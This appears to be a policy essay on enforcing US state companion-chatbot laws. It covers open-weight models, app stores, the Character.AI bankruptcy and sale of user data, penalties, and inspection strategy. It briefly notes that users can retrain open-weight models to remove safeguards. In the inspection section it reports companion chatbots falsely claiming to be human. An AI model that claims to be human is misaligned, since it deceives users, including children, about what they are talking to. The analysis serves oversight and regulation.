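If an app runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no model supplier can cut off its access, and its developers can retrain the model to remove any safeguards it had. "Nudification" sites often use altered versions of freely available image models. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California.

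The suit could work because a website has an address, a payment page and somebody who profits from it. It could not affect someone running the same model on a laptop, where no operator can show a notice or refer the user to a crisis line. Developers can build some protections into the weights before release, but skilled users can remove them. Inspectors are probably right to concentrate on hosted products, which are also much easier for teenagers to find.

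### Operators abroad or without a name

A regulator can enforce its rules against a foreign operator that wants to keep its customers in the regulator's country. Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because its age checks were inadequate. An anonymous developer who can relaunch the same app under a new name has far less to lose.

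App stores can reduce anonymity because they decide which apps to list. EU law requires them to collect and display traders' contact details. When Apple began enforcing this in February 2025, it removed more than 100,000 apps whose developers hadn't supplied the details, according to the analytics firm Appfigures. A chatbot law could similarly require a companion app to have a named operator and a local representative before a store lists it, though this wouldn't help with websites.

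### Twelve definitions of a chatbot

The state laws also cover different products. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the other laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. All the states except Hawaii exempt chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes, such as a limited feature in a video game. If a homework chatbot becomes a student's confidant, Nebraska's law could well cover it, but the operator could argue that Oregon's doesn't.

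Companies have good reason to lobby over these boundaries. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that tech companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Some of this lobbying is legitimate, since a company may see more readily than a legislator that a definition accidentally covers a hotel's booking assistant. But when an exemption depends on a product's purpose, the operator can dispute whether the rules apply before an inspector has tested anything.

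States could save work without agreeing on a definition by recording one set of test conversations and having each state grade it against its own statute. They could use a few extra accounts in each state to check whether the operator treats residents differently. Grading would still take twelve teams, but the states would only have to record the main set of conversations, which is the slow part, once.

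### Federal opposition and free speech

The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them but leave lawful child-safety rules alone. The task force's instructions contain no such exception, so it could still sue to block state chatbot laws that protect children, even if the proposed federal law would leave them in place.

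Safety requirements for chatbots also face a free-speech objection. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a state needs a much stronger reason to forbid some of them. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI raised this issue. She sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the case ended in a settlement and dismissal in October 2026, so it won't produce an appeal ruling.

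New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because they depend on the content of the replies. A one-hour session limit is easier to defend as regulation of a product. Legislatures can write statutes so that a court can strike down one rule and leave the rest. Even if a court struck down a whole chatbot statute, states could still use their general consumer protection laws.

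### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. After Garcia sued in 2024, several states began investigating it. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 the company voluntarily stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

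Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026. The complaint alleges, among other things, that the company marketed its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). Other states tried to negotiate safety terms with the company but couldn't reach an agreement.

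Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. In its filing, the company blamed high costs, possible litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement", according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The case is therefore poor evidence that safety enforcement destroys companies. Kentucky, the only state whose attorney general had sued, was still seeking its penalties.

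Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that 40 attorneys general sent the court two days after the filing. They objected that the limits for minors applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, didn't cover a feature called Stories, and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They wanted any buyer to accept conditions such as age checks that don't rely only on a typed birthdate, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters posing as licensed professionals. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

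At first the states got little of this. The judge indicated that he would overrule their objections, then approved the bidding rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed the standard contract for bidders, which contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to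 delete data.

The judge let the bid go ahead on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. An independent privacy ombudsman joined the case to advise the court on the sale of user data.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts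 or data of users under 18. Both sales need court approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out the minors' accounts helps the states, but it depends on the company knowing who is a minor. The October notice argued that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data", and those accounts would go to the buyer. So would the models, which the company trained partly on users' conversations. Jones notes that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove it from a model trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission has dealt with this problem before by ordering companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data.

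The limit on open-ended chat remains a company policy. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards. Adam's Law and New York's October law will restrict how Character.AI's chatbots may talk to children, but neither bans open-ended chat outright, so the new owner could bring it back.

### What a fine is worth when the money is gone

Kentucky is asking for $2,000 per willful violation. If the state has 1.3% of the 2.1 million minors' accounts, matching its share of the US population, about 27,000 children there had accounts. Penalties for one willful violation per child would total about $55 million, more than the $44.7 million in cash that the two winning bids bring in.

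Other creditors also want that money. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). In an American liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss generally rank behind ordinary creditors' claims, so Kentucky could win its case against the company and collect nothing. The buyer may not have to pay either, because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

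Raising a penalty above what a company can pay adds no deterrence. A company close to insolvency has even less incentive to comply, because the money it saves on safety may keep it in business for another month, while its creditors would bear most of the cost of a later fine.

Some measures still work when a company cannot pay a penalty. Kentucky's suit names the founders, whose personal money is separate from the company's. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state keep seeking an order to change a dangerous product, but stops it from collecting a penalty. Lawmakers could also require operators with many child users to carry insurance or post a bond while they are solvent, as some mining companies must to cover cleanup costs. An insurer would then have its own reason to ask for test results.

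Acting earlier would have helped too. About two years passed between Garcia's lawsuit and the bankruptcy. A narrow order during that time to make the company's own limits for minors binding might have helped children more than a large penalty at the end.

### Stores, suppliers and card companies

A regulator who can't reach an operator may be able to reach a company that the operator depends on.

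| Intermediary | What it can do | How an app can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove the app | Move to a website |
| Model supplier | Cut off access to the model | Rent another model or run an open-weight one |
| Hosting company | Take the servers offline | Move to another host, perhaps abroad |
| Card company | Stop payments | Use cryptocurrency or sell advertising |

Model providers can act much faster than a court. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the PIRG report. An American regulator might have needed months to act against FoloToy, which is based in Singapore.

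The same speed is a reason for caution, because a private company can act without holding a hearing or publishing its evidence. It may also have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, runs an app store and sells a chatbot that competes with some of the apps there, so if it removed a rival's app, the rival would have good reason to question the decision.

Intermediaries also tend to block too much, since they lose little by dropping a small customer. In July 2025 the games website itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies objected to some of the content, which hurt many developers who had done nothing illegal. A card company asked to police companion chatbots might drop every app that mentions romance, including those that verify their users are adults.

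Cutting off a model can make a product less safe. An app that loses access to OpenAI's model can switch to an open-weight one with weaker safeguards, and the regulator then has no supplier it can ask to cut off access. Cut-offs can still help, because switching takes work and some operators would rather fix the problem. FoloToy said it had done so.

A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to publish its finding, give the operator a short deadline, and ask an intermediary, such as a store or supplier, to act only if the operator ignored the deadline. The operator could appeal. In an emergency, the store could suspend new downloads immediately without cutting off existing users.

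### How to spend thirty inspections

Suppose a state can afford 30 full inspections a year. Inspecting only the 30 largest services would protect the most users per inspection. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Character.AI alone had 12 million monthly users. But operators outside the top 30 would know that they would not be inspected.

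If the state picked the apps at random, each of the 337 would have a 9% chance of being inspected each year. That is a weak threat, but it applies to every app, and random selection is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how common violations are. If 15 of the 30 inspected apps broke a rule, the share among all 337 would probably be between a third and two thirds.

Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but users rarely complain about failures they can't see, as New York City found with hiring software.

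A short automated test of every app could show the state which ones to investigate. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on companion platforms in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and one on Nastia said it was "not quite human" but felt "very much alive". Asking takes about a minute, so one person with accounts already open could question all 337 apps in a working day. The answers would matter in Washington state, whose law will require operators to prevent their chatbots from explicitly claiming to be human to any user, including adults.

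Suppose 34 of the 337 apps have a seriously defective crisis filter. Thirty random inspections would find about three of them. A short automated test that flags 80% of the defective apps and 10% of the others would flag about 57 apps, nearly half of them defective. Thirty random inspections of the flagged apps would find about 14 defective ones.

The state could reasonably give ten inspections to the largest services, fifteen to apps the short test flagged and five to apps picked at random, and move an app up the list after a credible complaint. Inspectors would find fewer violations in the random five than in the rest, but they would learn what the short test misses and catch operators that had fixed their products only for its questions. States could share the cost of the test, since 42 attorneys general have already agreed on a single court filing.

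### Should small firms be exempt?

Exempting small firms would make the list of firms to check much shorter. It would also spare companies with three employees the cost of lawyers in a dozen states, which a large competitor can easily afford. If only large companies can comply, users may have fewer products to choose from, and those companies may have less reason to improve theirs. Inspecting an app with 200 users also takes time that an inspector could spend on one with 2 million.

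But an exemption can leave out the dedicated companion apps, which did worst in the crisis-referral tests. It also gives companies a reason to stay under the threshold or to split a product among several firms.

Revenue is a particularly poor measure of danger. Character.AI had more than 2 million accounts registered to American minors and still couldn't pay its bills, so it would almost certainly have qualified for the audit exemption that Adam's Law gives companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

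Lawmakers can ease the duties that burden small firms most, such as audits, and keep the rest. An AI notice, a session timer and a visible crisis line cost little for a firm of any size, and an inspector can check all three on a small app in half a day.
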